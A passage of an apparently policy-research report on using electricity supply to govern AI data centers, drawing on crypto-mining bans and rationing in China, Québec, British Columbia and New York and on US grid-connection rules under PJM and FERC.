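| Share of the investment the owner could move | Very little | About two-thirds |
| Useful life | Decades | Three to seven years for chips, longer for buildings |
| Break-even power price at an existing site | About $96 per MWh | More than $1,000 per MWh |

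Smelters employ two to four times as many people per megawatt as Firmus expects to, but the political difference is larger. A smelter may have employed the same families for 40 years, and its closure could leave a town without its main employer. Firmus expects up to about 1,100 construction workers at its first site, but most of them will leave when it opens. If an AI company threatened to close, few local voters would stand to lose their jobs.

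The host could still lose money if it had spent heavily on the site. Like the owner of a new dam, a utility that builds a line and a power station for one data center has debts to repay and no other large customer. Firmus says it will pay for new substations on its own land, which reduces this risk. A government can also demand an exit payment, as Meridian did, so that the company bears the loss if it leaves. The loss may be small anyway where many other customers are waiting for power.

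A smelter owner can plausibly say that another $20 per MWh would force it to close, but an AI company can't. However, an AI company's wealth lets it more easily abandon a site over a condition it strongly dislikes, such as a government veto over training runs. AI companies are therefore more likely to threaten to leave over government control than over the price of electricity.

### When a host has the most leverage

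The part of a data center that can leave is worth more than the part that can't, but it loses value quickly. If the computing hardware in Epoch AI's 1 GW model site loses its value evenly over five years, and everything else over fifteen, the owner has this much left in the site:

| Age of the site | Hardware the owner could move | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| New | $30 billion | $14 billion |
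| 2 years | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| 4 years | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 years, with chips due for replacement | $0 | $9 billion |

Moving the hardware preserves its value only if another site has power, since chips lose value even when idle. The new site must also suit the equipment. Curtis told the committee that Firmus designs its buildings around the particular computers it will install, which makes them cheaper and more efficient. A company that designs all its sites this way may find its chips harder to move than it expected.

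A government's leverage is therefore probably greatest when the buildings are complete, the chips have arrived and the company has nowhere else to plug them in. It could then demand concessions worth up to the cost of an idle year, about $9 billion per gigawatt. That would deter later investors, though, so a government that expects to host more than one data center should state its conditions before construction, even though its leverage is smaller then.

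The company's bargaining position improves in one respect over time, because once the chips reach the end of their useful life, it can leave without sacrificing any hardware. It might also recover much of the $9 billion still tied up in the site by selling the building, since another AI company would value the power connection. Tiwai Point and Bell Bay took decades to get old enough that their owners could credibly threaten to close them, while a data center could reach a similar point in five years.

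The host may get a chance to renegotiate even sooner, when the power contract expires. Firmus chose a three-year contract for its first site to give itself time to arrange 10- to 15-year deals that would support new power stations. Aurora Energy (2026), the state-owned retailer that signed the contract, says the increase in supply starts in August 2026, so the contract should expire around 2029. Curtis said that Firmus had many options on the Australian mainland if Tasmania did not want it. The state will have more reason to take that seriously in 2029 if any of those sites has spare power by then.

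## Crypto mining: rationing, bans and relocation

When governments cut off their power, many crypto miners shipped their computers to other countries and started again, as AI companies may threaten to do. China's 2021 ban stopped a large part of the world's Bitcoin mining, but global mining recovered in about six months, and some mining never left China. Narrower restrictions in Québec and British Columbia kept power available for other customers without visibly affecting mining worldwide.

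Crypto mines are the closest precedent for AI data centers, but they are much easier to move. A mining machine is about the size of a large toaster and can be running at a new site within weeks if the site has power.

### China's ban

Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, confirmed that Chinese miners moved their machines across the country every year, using cheap hydropower in Sichuan during the rainy season and mostly coal power in Xinjiang during the dry season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the rainy season to 61.1 percent at its peak, while Xinjiang's share fell from 55.1 percent to 9.6 percent.

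In June 2021 the government banned mining throughout the country. Its reasons were financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. The best-known estimates of what happened next come from a research group at the University of Cambridge. The table combines Rauchs's figures with those in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

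| Share of global Bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's share had dropped by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so the ban sped up a shift that had other causes. The figure of zero for August 2021 is almost certainly wrong because of how Cambridge measures the shares.

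### How Cambridge locates miners

Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and divide the coins. A pool can see the internet address from which each member connects. A few pools regularly send Cambridge a summary of their members' computing power by country, and Cambridge applies those proportions to the whole network:

mining in a country = country's share of the sampled pools × total network guessing rate

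The sampled pools account for only 32 to 38 percent of the network, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and most of them once had their headquarters in China. The larger problem is that miners can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy. Cambridge's map showed Germany with 3.1 percent of global mining and Ireland with 2 percent, although the researchers know of no significant mines in either country.

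China's recorded share of mining jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22.3 percent in September. Miners could hardly have found hidden buildings and power for that many machines in a month. Cambridge's researchers think many of them kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, then switched to Chinese proxies once they felt safer. Miners usually have reason to connect through a nearby server, because a slow connection can lose them the reward for a block. They accept that risk when they fear the police, so the map is least reliable just after a crackdown.

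Anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly new blocks appear, even if miners disguise their locations. The total fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s, or 10¹⁸ guesses a second) on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it had climbed back to 194 EH/s, close to the level before the ban. Single-day estimates are noisy because finding a block is partly luck, but Cambridge's country figures imply monthly averages of about 120 EH/s in both June and August. The ban therefore shut down many machines, at least for a while.

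By a rough estimate, the ban stopped two-thirds of Chinese mining. If the network ran at about 190 EH/s before the ban and China had 46 percent of it, Chinese miners supplied around 87 EH/s. Cambridge recorded 30 EH/s in China in September. If most of those machines had been running all summer, about a third of the industry had stayed in place.

### Mining that stayed in China

China still had about 14 percent of global mining at the end of October 2025, according to Hashrate Index figures that LexisNexis reports. That put it third, behind the United States and Russia. The network was then running at about 1,000 EH/s, so China's share was roughly 140 EH/s, more than before the ban. With machines like the two Bitmain models compared earlier, that much mining would use 1.9 to 3.2 GW, about as much as two or three of the largest AI data centers.

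The miners stay hidden by using many small sites and electricity that does not pass through the public grid. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) cites equipment suppliers who describe large shipments to Xinjiang, although no public data shows where in China the mining happens. LexisNexis also reports that miners are taking advantage of a data center boom in some energy-rich provinces. A power plant or data center with spare electricity and no other buyer has a good reason to sell to a miner and keep quiet about it. China's experience suggests that even a strong state has trouble enforcing a power ban when the local supplier profits from breaking it.

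### Kazakhstan and the United States

Kazakhstan was a natural destination for miners leaving China because it was next door and had cheap coal power. Its recorded mining peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Even machines as efficient as the S19K Pro would need about 630 MW to reach that rate, and most machines of the time used more power per guess.

Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity. Repeated outages in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest in January 2022 forced miners to suspend operations. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners, and in late January the national grid operator cut off registered ones too. By then the country's mining had dropped to 24.8 EH/s. A 2023 law required miners to hold licenses and largely limited their grid purchases to surplus electricity.

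Miners were probably only one cause of the shortage, since the country's power plants were old and unreliable. Still, China's decision had sent a large new load to a neighbor that had no part in the decision and little time to prepare. A country that refuses AI data centers could likewise shift their demand onto neighboring grids.

Russia's recorded mining fell from 13.6 EH/s in August 2021 to 8.7 EH/s in January 2022, even though the country had seemed likely to benefit as well, with its abundant energy and long border with China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that political risk put miners off, because Russia's central bank was campaigning for a ban of its own.

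The United States gained the most. Its mining grew from 42.7 EH/s to 71 EH/s over the same five months, an increase larger than Kazakhstan's whole industry. At the end of 2021, Georgia had 31 percent of American mining, and Texas and Kentucky had 11 percent each. Cambridge lists cheap electricity, available space at hosting sites and favorable state laws as possible explanations. Some of the growth came from new machines, which the figures do not separate from machines that left China. American mining was already growing quickly before the ban, from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 EH/s in June.

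### Québec: from a halt to a ration

Québec has cheap hydropower, and by early 2018 miners had asked its state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, for several thousand megawatts. Utility Dive reports that the utility stopped processing their requests while the province worked out a policy. In June it asked the provincial energy regulator, the Régie de l’énergie, to create a separate class of customer for miners. The regulator provisionally approved the suspension, along with a tariff high enough to discourage new mining.

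After hearings that summer and fall, the regulator issued its main decision in April 2019. It set aside 300 MW for new mining projects. Hydro-Québec had already promised 158 MW to existing miners, and the municipal utilities that buy power from it had promised 210 MW, so mining could have 668 MW in total:

158 MW + 210 MW + 300 MW = 668 MW

Hydro-Québec had wanted to auction the new block, with bids starting at one Canadian cent per kWh above the normal rate. The regulator refused and applied the ordinary business rates. Miners would pay 15 cents per kWh for any power they used without authorization.

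Two conditions came with the new power. Miners had to accept interruptible service, cutting their use by 95 percent for up to 300 hours a year when Hydro-Québec asked. They also had to compete for a place, and Hydro-Québec would score each bid on what it offered per megawatt:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Direct jobs in Québec per MW | 30% |
| Total payroll of those jobs per MW | 30% |
| Investment in Québec per MW | 30% |
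| Reuse of waste heat | 10% |

Hydro-Québec's *Québec blockchain industry* (2019) announced the call for bids that June, with at least 50 MW reserved for projects of 5 MW or less. Few miners took part. The figures come from the Régie de l'énergie's *D-2021-007* (2021).

| Stage | Companies | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Registered to bid | 23 | |
| Submitted a bid | 19 | 92 MW |
| Received an acceptance | 14 | 60 MW |
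| Signed a preliminary agreement | 5 | 32.6 MW |

Hydro-Québec had planned to use the scoring system to rank the bids and pick the best combination, but the bids came to less than a third of the available power, so it accepted every project that met the minimum requirements. The bidders promised less than one job per megawatt, far below what the consulting firm KPMG had estimated. A government can use a competition to get better terms only if companies want more power than is available.

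It is unclear why demand collapsed. The price of Bitcoin had fallen steeply during 2018, and many of the earlier requests were probably speculative, since a company could ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. The curtailment rule alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, because a miner would lose only about 3 percent of the year's output even if Hydro-Québec curtailed power for all 300 hours.

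### Curtailment in practice

The interruptions worked well. In the winter of 2021–22, Hydro-Québec had its own mining customers cut their power use 30 times, for a total of 116 hours. According to the utility's *Usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2023), these customers cut up to 75 MW, and miners on the municipal networks typically cut another 92 MW. Together that was nearly half of the 368 MW promised to existing miners. The cuts came on cold mornings and evenings, when electric heating strains Québec's grid the most.

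Hydro-Québec's own customers cut their demand by about 70 MW during the first 100 hours, but by only 2 or 3 MW after that. Most had probably agreed to only 100 hours, which was also the limit on Hydro-Québec's calls on the municipal networks. Miners honored their contracts, but a utility that needs more reductions late in the winter has to have contracted for them in advance.

Hydro-Québec also looked for small mines below the 50 kW threshold at which the special rules begin. It tracked 41 such customers in 2022, of which 15 had declared themselves. The utility found the other 26. They used about 5,600 MWh in total, including any heating and lighting, because the mining had no separate meter. This suggests that a utility that wants to find unreported computing can find some of it, though it cannot know how much it missed.

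### Québec closes the block

About 270 MW of the block was still unused, and in November 2021 the regulator decided to hand it out on a first-come, first-served basis. Hydro-Québec never opened applications, and a year later it asked the regulator to suspend the plan because its forecasts had changed and it expected to have to buy large amounts of extra winter power. The day after that request, the provincial government issued an order asking the regulator to protect supply for strategic industries and the shift away from fossil fuels.

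Mining companies objected. Bitfarms complained that Hydro-Québec had been telling customers the opening was imminent, and HIVE argued that Hydro-Québec did not deserve the regulator's help because it had ignored the regulator's instructions. The Cree First Nation of Waswanipi wanted an exception for projects that reused their heat, such as its planned greenhouses.

The Régie de l'énergie's *Décision relative à la demande d'ordonnance de sauvegarde* (2023) suspended the process for everyone. The regulator's main reason was that allocating power is hard to undo. Miners would probably claim the 270 MW soon, and Hydro-Québec could not then disconnect customers that had lawfully started operating. If the suspension proved mistaken, the miners would have lost only a few months.

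The same reasoning would favor pausing AI connections while a government decides what conditions to attach, although the pause would cost the companies more.

Under Hydro-Québec's *Rate CB*, crypto mining projects of 50 kW or more now need the Québec government's approval. The province's threshold for AI data centers is 5 MW. In a few years, Québec moved from a market-like competition to case-by-case political permission. This gives the government more control but makes its decisions harder for companies to predict.

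### Can a utility refuse power because of its use?

Utilities usually have a legal duty to serve everyone in their territory on fair terms. The forestry company Conifex brought a court case over whether British Columbia could suspend that duty for crypto mining.

Conifex applied in April 2022 to connect two computing sites of 150 MW each. That December the provincial cabinet ordered the utilities regulator to release BC Hydro, the main utility, for 18 months from any obligation to serve new mining projects. The order named both Conifex sites, and BC Hydro removed them from its connection queue. The order did not affect a smaller Conifex site, which was further along and would start at 3 MW.

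The province's law prohibits "undue discrimination" between customers. Conifex argued that refusing power to miners was discrimination by end use, and old cases supported this argument. In 1907 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a by-law that made distilleries pay more for water, and in 1951 an Ontario court stopped a city from cutting off water to a rendering plant whose smell annoyed the public. Conifex also said its mines would not burden other customers, because BC Hydro's rules already made large new users pay for their own connections.

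The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected these arguments in March 2025. Its judgment, *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (Riley, 2025), upheld the order on two separate grounds.

The narrower ground was that miners differ from other customers because they use enormous amounts of electricity almost constantly. Conifex's two sites would use about 2.5 million MWh a year, more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site. All the pending mining requests totaled 16 million MWh, enough for 1.5 million homes in a province where BC Hydro served 2 million. Paying for a connection does not create more electricity, so this demand could force BC Hydro to build new supply and raise everyone's rates. The law allows a utility to treat customers differently for reasons like these.

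The broader ground was that the cabinet, unlike the regulator, could act for wider policy reasons if the order fitted the purposes of the utilities law. Riley described those purposes as meeting the public's energy needs safely, reliably and fairly, in line with the government's energy policy.

Neither ground clearly supports refusing power to an AI company because its models might be dangerous. A dangerous training run can draw as much electricity as a harmless one, so the way the site uses power would not justify treating it differently. AI safety is also not closely related to the energy policy the court had in mind. Such a refusal would be uncomfortably similar to the rendering plant case, where the city used a utility service to punish something unrelated to the service. A government that wanted to attach safety conditions would have a stronger legal basis if it passed a new law. British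 Columbia passed one for mining in May 2024, while the case was still in the courts, and used it to extend the pause to the end of 2025. It later announced plans for a permanent ban.

Conifex had already told BC Hydro, in May 2024, that the two sites would serve AI customers instead of mining cryptocurrency. It argued that its connection requests could proceed unchanged because the electrical details were the same. The court left that question to the regulator. Either way, the episode shows a weakness in rules that depend on what a customer says it will do with its computers. British Columbia has since adopted separate limits for AI data centers, which makes relabeling a project less useful.

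A second Canadian case went further because the mine was already running. *Electricity supply for cryptocurrency mining* (Blake, 2025) describes how Blockchain Labrador built a mine in Wabush and then asked for 20 MW of firm power. The utility could not supply that much and temporarily gave the company 7.75 MW that an ore mine had reserved but did not yet need. While the regulator was considering the request, the provincial cabinet exempted the utility from supplying crypto miners. The exemption protected existing customers, but a temporary contract did not make the company one. The company lost its appeal in 2025. A developer that builds before negotiating for power takes a similar risk.

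### New York's rules

New York tried two approaches, one aimed at electricity bills and the other at pollution. In early 2018, two mining companies in the city of Plattsburgh used so much cheap hydropower that average household bills rose by $10 a month, according to Utility Dive. State regulators let municipal utilities charge more to customers with a peak demand above 300 kW and annual use above 250 kWh per square foot. These tariffs apply regardless of what the computers are doing, so a miner could not escape them by claiming to run AI, and an AI data center would easily exceed both thresholds.

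The better-known measure came in November 2022, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a two-year moratorium. It stopped the state from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supply crypto mines directly, and from renewing existing permits if that would allow more mining. Legislators were reacting to companies that had revived old power plants to run mines beside them. The moratorium exempted applications already filed, so it did not close the best-known of these plants, Greenidge on Seneca Lake.

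The moratorium did not apply to miners who bought their electricity from the grid. New York had almost 10 percent of American mining at the end of 2021, and much of it could continue as before. The law is still a useful precedent for regulating companies that generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, because a state that can no longer control them through the connection may still control their permits to burn gas.

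### What changed locally and worldwide

Québec and British Columbia achieved their main aim of keeping electricity for other customers. Québec withheld about 270 MW and could, in the coldest weather, switch off much of the mining it did allow. British Columbia avoided supplying proposed mining projects that would together have used about 1.8 GW on average, although miners would probably never have built them all.

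The worldwide effects were too small to see. In late July 2026, *Bitcoin mining capitulation* put the network's guessing rate at about 868 EH/s. At the efficiencies of the two Bitmain machines, that takes between 12 and 20 GW, so Québec's 270 MW is around 2 percent of the network's power use. The guessing rate roughly quadrupled between February 2022 and late 2025, while several Canadian provinces were turning miners away.

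The effect of China's ban was large and worldwide, but it lasted only about six months. The difficulty adjustment helped the industry recover by raising the remaining miners' earnings, which gave them a reason to buy or house the idle machines. Cambridge also cites research that found the ban had made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. Miners had left Sichuan's hydropower behind, and many of the places they moved to burned more fossil fuel.

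Falling revenue has held mining back for longer than the ban did. The network shrank by about 12 percent between its late-2025 peak and July 2026, and *Bitcoin mining capitulation* reports a downward trend lasting 287 consecutive days. Many owners have found it more profitable to use their sites for AI. No government ordered these changes, and offering a grid connection at the usual price would not attract the lost mining to any country.

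Of the four aims of governing AI through electricity, crypto mining offers the strongest evidence on steering, because governments repeatedly changed where miners operated. They slowed the industry only when the country with the largest share acted, and the slowdown was brief. On seeing, China lost track of much of its mining industry by banning it, while Québec kept mining legal and knew to within a few megawatts how much power its registered miners were using.

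### Where AI differs from mining

Mining is easier to scatter than frontier training. Each mining machine works independently and needs only a basic internet connection, so an owner can split a large mine among dozens of barns and warehouses. Hydro-Québec told its regulator that miners could easily divide their load among several sites or move it to another jurisdiction. Chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, which favors putting them close together. The computing equipment at New Carlisle uses more power at full capacity than Québec's entire 668 MW for mining, and a site that size is too large to hide in a warehouse. Running AI models for users is easier to spread out than training, so a ban on AI data centers would probably lead operators to hide some of that work before they hid training.

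AI companies would also lose much more than miners while moving. At the hashprice of October 2025, an S21 XP mining machine running on power at $50 per MWh earned about $100 per MWh after its electricity bill. At that rate, three months of downtime would have cost a miner about $216,000 per megawatt. An AI site that loses $9 billion per gigawatt in an idle year would lose about $2.3 million per megawatt over the same three months, or ten times as much. The larger loss gives governments more leverage over AI companies, but it also gives the companies more reason to spend heavily on getting around a refusal.

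An AI developer refused power would take longer than a miner to find another site. A basic mine needs a shed, transformers and many fans, and in 2021 American hosting companies had space and power to offer. An AI data center takes two to three years to build, needs far more elaborate cooling, and may suit only one kind of chip. It also has to join the same connection queues as everybody else. If those queues stay long, a refusal will probably delay an AI project by years, compared with months for a miner. A surplus of half-finished sites abroad would shorten the delay considerably.

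The world's total AI compute might take longer to recover from a ban than crypto mining did. Anyone who could pay could buy new mining machines to replace those stranded in China, but AI developers cannot quickly replace tens of thousands of advanced chips. Because these chips are scarce, any that the ban left idle would sell almost immediately unless export controls prevented the sale, so a country that shut down its AI data centers could end up supplying its rivals with hardware.

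A temporary fall in computing also matters more for AI than for Bitcoin. The Bitcoin network adjusts to keep issuing coins at a steady rate, so the world lost almost no production when China's miners shut down. AI has no such adjustment, so a ban by a country with a large share of AI compute could slow progress for a while, even if every chip eventually ran again elsewhere. The government would also give up far more than China did, since it would lose the use of the AI systems as well as the investment.

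## How a data center gets connected, and who can refuse it

A large data center in the United States needs permission from several bodies, and each can refuse only for certain reasons. A county can reject the site because of noise or traffic, and a utility can delay the connection until new lines are built. Neither has clear authority to refuse a company on the grounds that its AI models might be dangerous, though a state legislature could create that authority. In China, some local governments already consider which chips a data center uses when they set its electricity price.

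### From a field to a running data center

Suppose a company wants to build a 1 GW data center in Ohio, one of the 13 states where PJM runs the grid. The project has to get through eight steps, several of which overlap. The times below are rough and vary widely by location.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time | Lawful grounds for refusal | What the applicant discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | County, city or township | Several months to two years | Conflict with land-use rules, noise, traffic, water use | Site plan, building size, local effects |
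| Connection request and deposit | Local utility | Weeks, plus any backlog | Incomplete application, no right to the land, unpaid deposit | Location, megawatts, growth schedule |
| Engineering study | Utility, with PJM checking wider effects | Three months to more than a year | Unsafe design; otherwise the study sets a date and a cost | How the equipment behaves electrically |
| Grid upgrades | Utility, plus a state siting board for major lines | One to six years | No need for the line, or a harmful route | Proof that the company can pay |
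| Supply contract | Utility or power supplier, on terms the state oversees | Months, often during the study | Poor credit, or refusal of the standard terms | Finances and expected demand |
| Environmental permits | Mainly the state environmental agency | Months to more than a year | Pollution above legal limits, damage to wetlands | Generators, fuel and emissions |
| First power | Utility | Weeks to months | Failed tests or unfinished upgrades | Test results |
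| Operation | Utility and PJM | Continuous | Grid emergency, unpaid bills, breach of technical rules | Metered demand, and in some regions live data and forecasts |

Local officials have the most freedom to refuse a data center, but where zoning rules list data centers as a permitted use, they have to approve any project that meets the standards. Elsewhere, the company needs a rezoning or a special permit, which elected officials can vote down after a public hearing. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, ended automatic approval in March 2025. Courts can also overturn an approval. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, an enormous proposed campus, because the county had not properly notified the public.

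Local officials often don't know whose data center they are approving. Developers commonly apply through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

The connection request goes to the local utility, which owns the wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, says in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that PJM's tariff (its published rates and rules) contains no study requirements specific to large loads. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has more detailed rules, including a $10,000 application fee and study deposits totaling up to $325,000. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests, but they are trivial for a site that will cost $44 billion.

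Engineers then study whether the grid can supply the site without overloading lines or letting the voltage drift too far, and how the site will behave when something goes wrong. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led data centers to switch to backup power, disconnecting more than 3 GW of demand from the grid in the largest event of its kind so far. Voltage across the region rose until grid operators restored normal conditions.

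Such events give grid operators a good technical reason to ask about a data center's batteries and power converters, and perhaps about its computing. Mughees and colleagues note that a large training run can drop from nearly full power to about a quarter of it within seconds when the chips pause to exchange data, then recover just as fast. A utility could therefore justify asking whether a site will train large models. But if the company replied that its batteries would smooth out the swings, the utility would have little reason to ask what the chips are doing.

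### Who pays for new lines

If the study finds that the grid needs more capacity, new lines and substations take roughly four to six years to build. Installing better conductors, or sensors that show when an existing line can safely carry more power, often takes one to three years, according to industry groups that FERC cites.

PJM's tariff requires a customer who files a new request for transmission service to pay for every upgrade that would not have happened without the request. Most data centers instead buy power as customers of a local utility, which puts the upgrades in its own local plan and recovers the cost from everyone in its zone. For the largest regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among zones by their share of peak demand and the other half by how much they use each line.

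Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's rural electric cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, less than 3 percent of the cost of a 1 GW AI site. Even on the lowest earlier estimate, a year's delay would cost the company building such a site $1.8 billion, so it should be willing to pay the full $1.2 billion for upgrades if that got it connected a year sooner. Regulators have not yet settled whether it must pay. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states criticized FERC for leaving the question open.

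### Contracts, permits and the switch

A supply contract can remove far more speculative projects than a study deposit. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped taking on new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because requests far exceeded what its lines could carry. In July 2025 the state's utilities commission approved terms that require a data center above 25 MW to pay for at least 85 percent of its contracted power for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. The terms cut requests from about 30 GW to 13 GW without the commission judging the merits of any project.

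Environmental agencies mostly look at a data center's backup generators. A 1 GW site that relied on 2.5 MW diesel engines would need about 400 of them, and the company has to show that their exhaust will stay within legal limits. Federal law gives agencies a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of air pollution, while smaller sources often get permits within months. Air pollution rules also cover gas turbines that a company installs to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

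The utility tests the site's equipment before supplying full power, and the data center then increases its demand in stages. SPP allows a large load to change its demand by at most 20 MW a minute, so a 1 GW site needs at least 50 minutes to go from zero to full power. SPP also requires live data on the site's demand and equipment that lets the grid company disconnect the site remotely. FERC is concerned that PJM has no similar requirements.

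A company can sometimes start operating a data center before the grid upgrades are finished. In June 2026 FERC approved an SPP service that, for up to seven years, supplies large loads when the grid has room and can interrupt them when it doesn't. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create an interim service for data centers built beside power plants. In *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, Foley & Lardner expects these sites to start running sooner because they won't have to wait for every upgrade.

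### The duty to serve

American utilities usually have a local monopoly. In return, state law requires them to serve everyone in their territory on published terms. A utility can tell a data center to wait, post security or pay for equipment, but it generally can't refuse a customer because it dislikes their business. The Conifex ruling confirmed that British Columbia's cabinet could suspend a similar duty for crypto miners, but a utility could not have done so alone.

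Federal and state law also prohibit undue discrimination, but regulators let utilities treat customers differently when the differences between them affect costs or grid operation. FERC, for example, allowed SPP to impose extra studies and controls on large loads because their size and speed of connection create unusual problems. SPP's rules cover any new commercial or industrial customer of 50 MW or more on its high-voltage lines, whether it is a steel mill or a data center. A rule that singled out frontier training would be harder to defend, because training a dangerous model does not necessarily strain the grid more than other computing, such as rendering films.

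The duty to serve becomes hard to meet when the region doesn't have enough power. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that from data centers. In November 2025 its independent market monitor, a firm that watches for abuses in PJM's markets, asked FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse service to large loads it could not supply reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any rule without that authority. Reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to fix it.

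The decision left open whether PJM could ever have such a power. Consumer advocates from five states had argued that without it PJM's reviews were little more than a formality. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM had no good way to control the growth in demand but opposed rationing connections. He wanted faster construction of power plants and incentives for data centers to use less electricity. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, which might have welcomed a limit on data centers, objected partly because the monitor's request would intrude on the states' authority.

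### What Washington controls and what the states control

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. States regulate retail sales to the final user, local distribution, and the siting of power plants and data centers. A 1 GW data center falls under both federal and state authority because it draws power through the interstate grid but usually buys it at retail.

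FERC had historically avoided regulating load connections, but in October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads to the transmission system. The proposal covered loads above 20 MW and would have given faster studies to those that agreed to curtailment. It also suggested that large loads pay for all the upgrades they required. According to the law firm White & Case, the Energy Department argued that federal terms were now necessary to keep wholesale rates fair. State regulators opposed the proposal, which they saw as a threat to their authority over retail service.

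FERC chose a narrower approach. On June 18, 2026, it issued orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, SPP, and the operators for California, New England, New York and the Midwest. Each had to show that its rules for large loads were adequate or propose better ones. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested four main changes:

- a definition of a large load, such as a new site of 50 MW or more connected at above 69 kilovolts;
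- a standard application, with fees and commitments that increase as the project advances;
- a study that takes no more than 60 to 90 days;
- continuing duties to supply forecasts and live data and to allow remote disconnection in an emergency.

Applicants would also have to disclose any similar requests for the same data center. This would help PJM avoid planning for the same project several times, but it would not reveal which AI models the company intended to train.

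FERC justified the orders by noting that someone, usually the local utility, requests transmission service on the data center's behalf. Studying that request affects the cost of the interstate grid, which FERC regulates. FERC explicitly left retail sale terms, the choice of retail supplier and data center siting to the states. David LaCerte, one of the five commissioners, warned that FERC would write the rules itself if the operators failed to. He called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

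### The plan FERC rejected

PJM went further in a plan it filed in August 2026. From June 2027, a new data center of 50 MW or more that did not bring its own new generating capacity would be among the first to lose power during a shortage. PJM would also stop buying capacity for these sites in its auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. A company could avoid both measures by contracting for new capacity.

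FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. PJM was trying to impose obligations directly on data centers, which are mostly retail customers, and, in the order's words, to "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, 2026). That decision belongs to the states. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. FERC accepted only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads.

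This appears consistent with FERC's interest in remote disconnection, because disconnecting a site to protect transmission equipment is part of running the interstate grid, while choosing which customers go without power in a shortage is a decision about retail service. If PJM can't make that choice to keep the grid reliable, it would have an even weaker case for making it on grounds of AI safety.

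The shortage is real, though its size is uncertain. Gayed reports that PJM's July auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 MW short of what the region needs, even at the maximum price of $325 per MW per day. PJM therefore planned a separate purchase from new power plants, at an average price of up to $555. FERC accepted the basic design in September but suspended it until February 2027 while it considers who should pay. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, which cut the purchase from an initial target of 6,800 MW to perhaps 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

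Making AI companies pay for this capacity would barely affect their plans. Leaving aside PJM's reserve margin, a 1 GW site would pay about $119 million a year at the auction price and $203 million at the higher price. The difference is about 1 percent of what the site costs to own and run. Being first in line for curtailment would have mattered more to a company that needed uninterrupted service.

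The change in the forecasts shows why governments want better information about planned data centers. The Energy Department has asked for the ability to track continuously whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). The department wants the right customers to pay for new power plants. A government interested in AI could use the same records to see where large sites are likely to be built, but it would still need to find out who would use the sites.

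Grid operators filed their responses to the June orders on November 16, about when the longest extension FERC had offered would have expired. PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. PJM's review would take much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested, but studying loads and plants together could show that a new power plant near a data center makes some new lines unnecessary, which might save more time than the longer review adds.

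### Texas can do what PJM could not

Texas has its own grid, with few links to other states, so most of its electricity business falls outside FERC's jurisdiction. The state legislature can regulate the grid operator, the utilities and retail customers in a single law. It did so in Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. The law generally applies to new customers of 75 MW or more.

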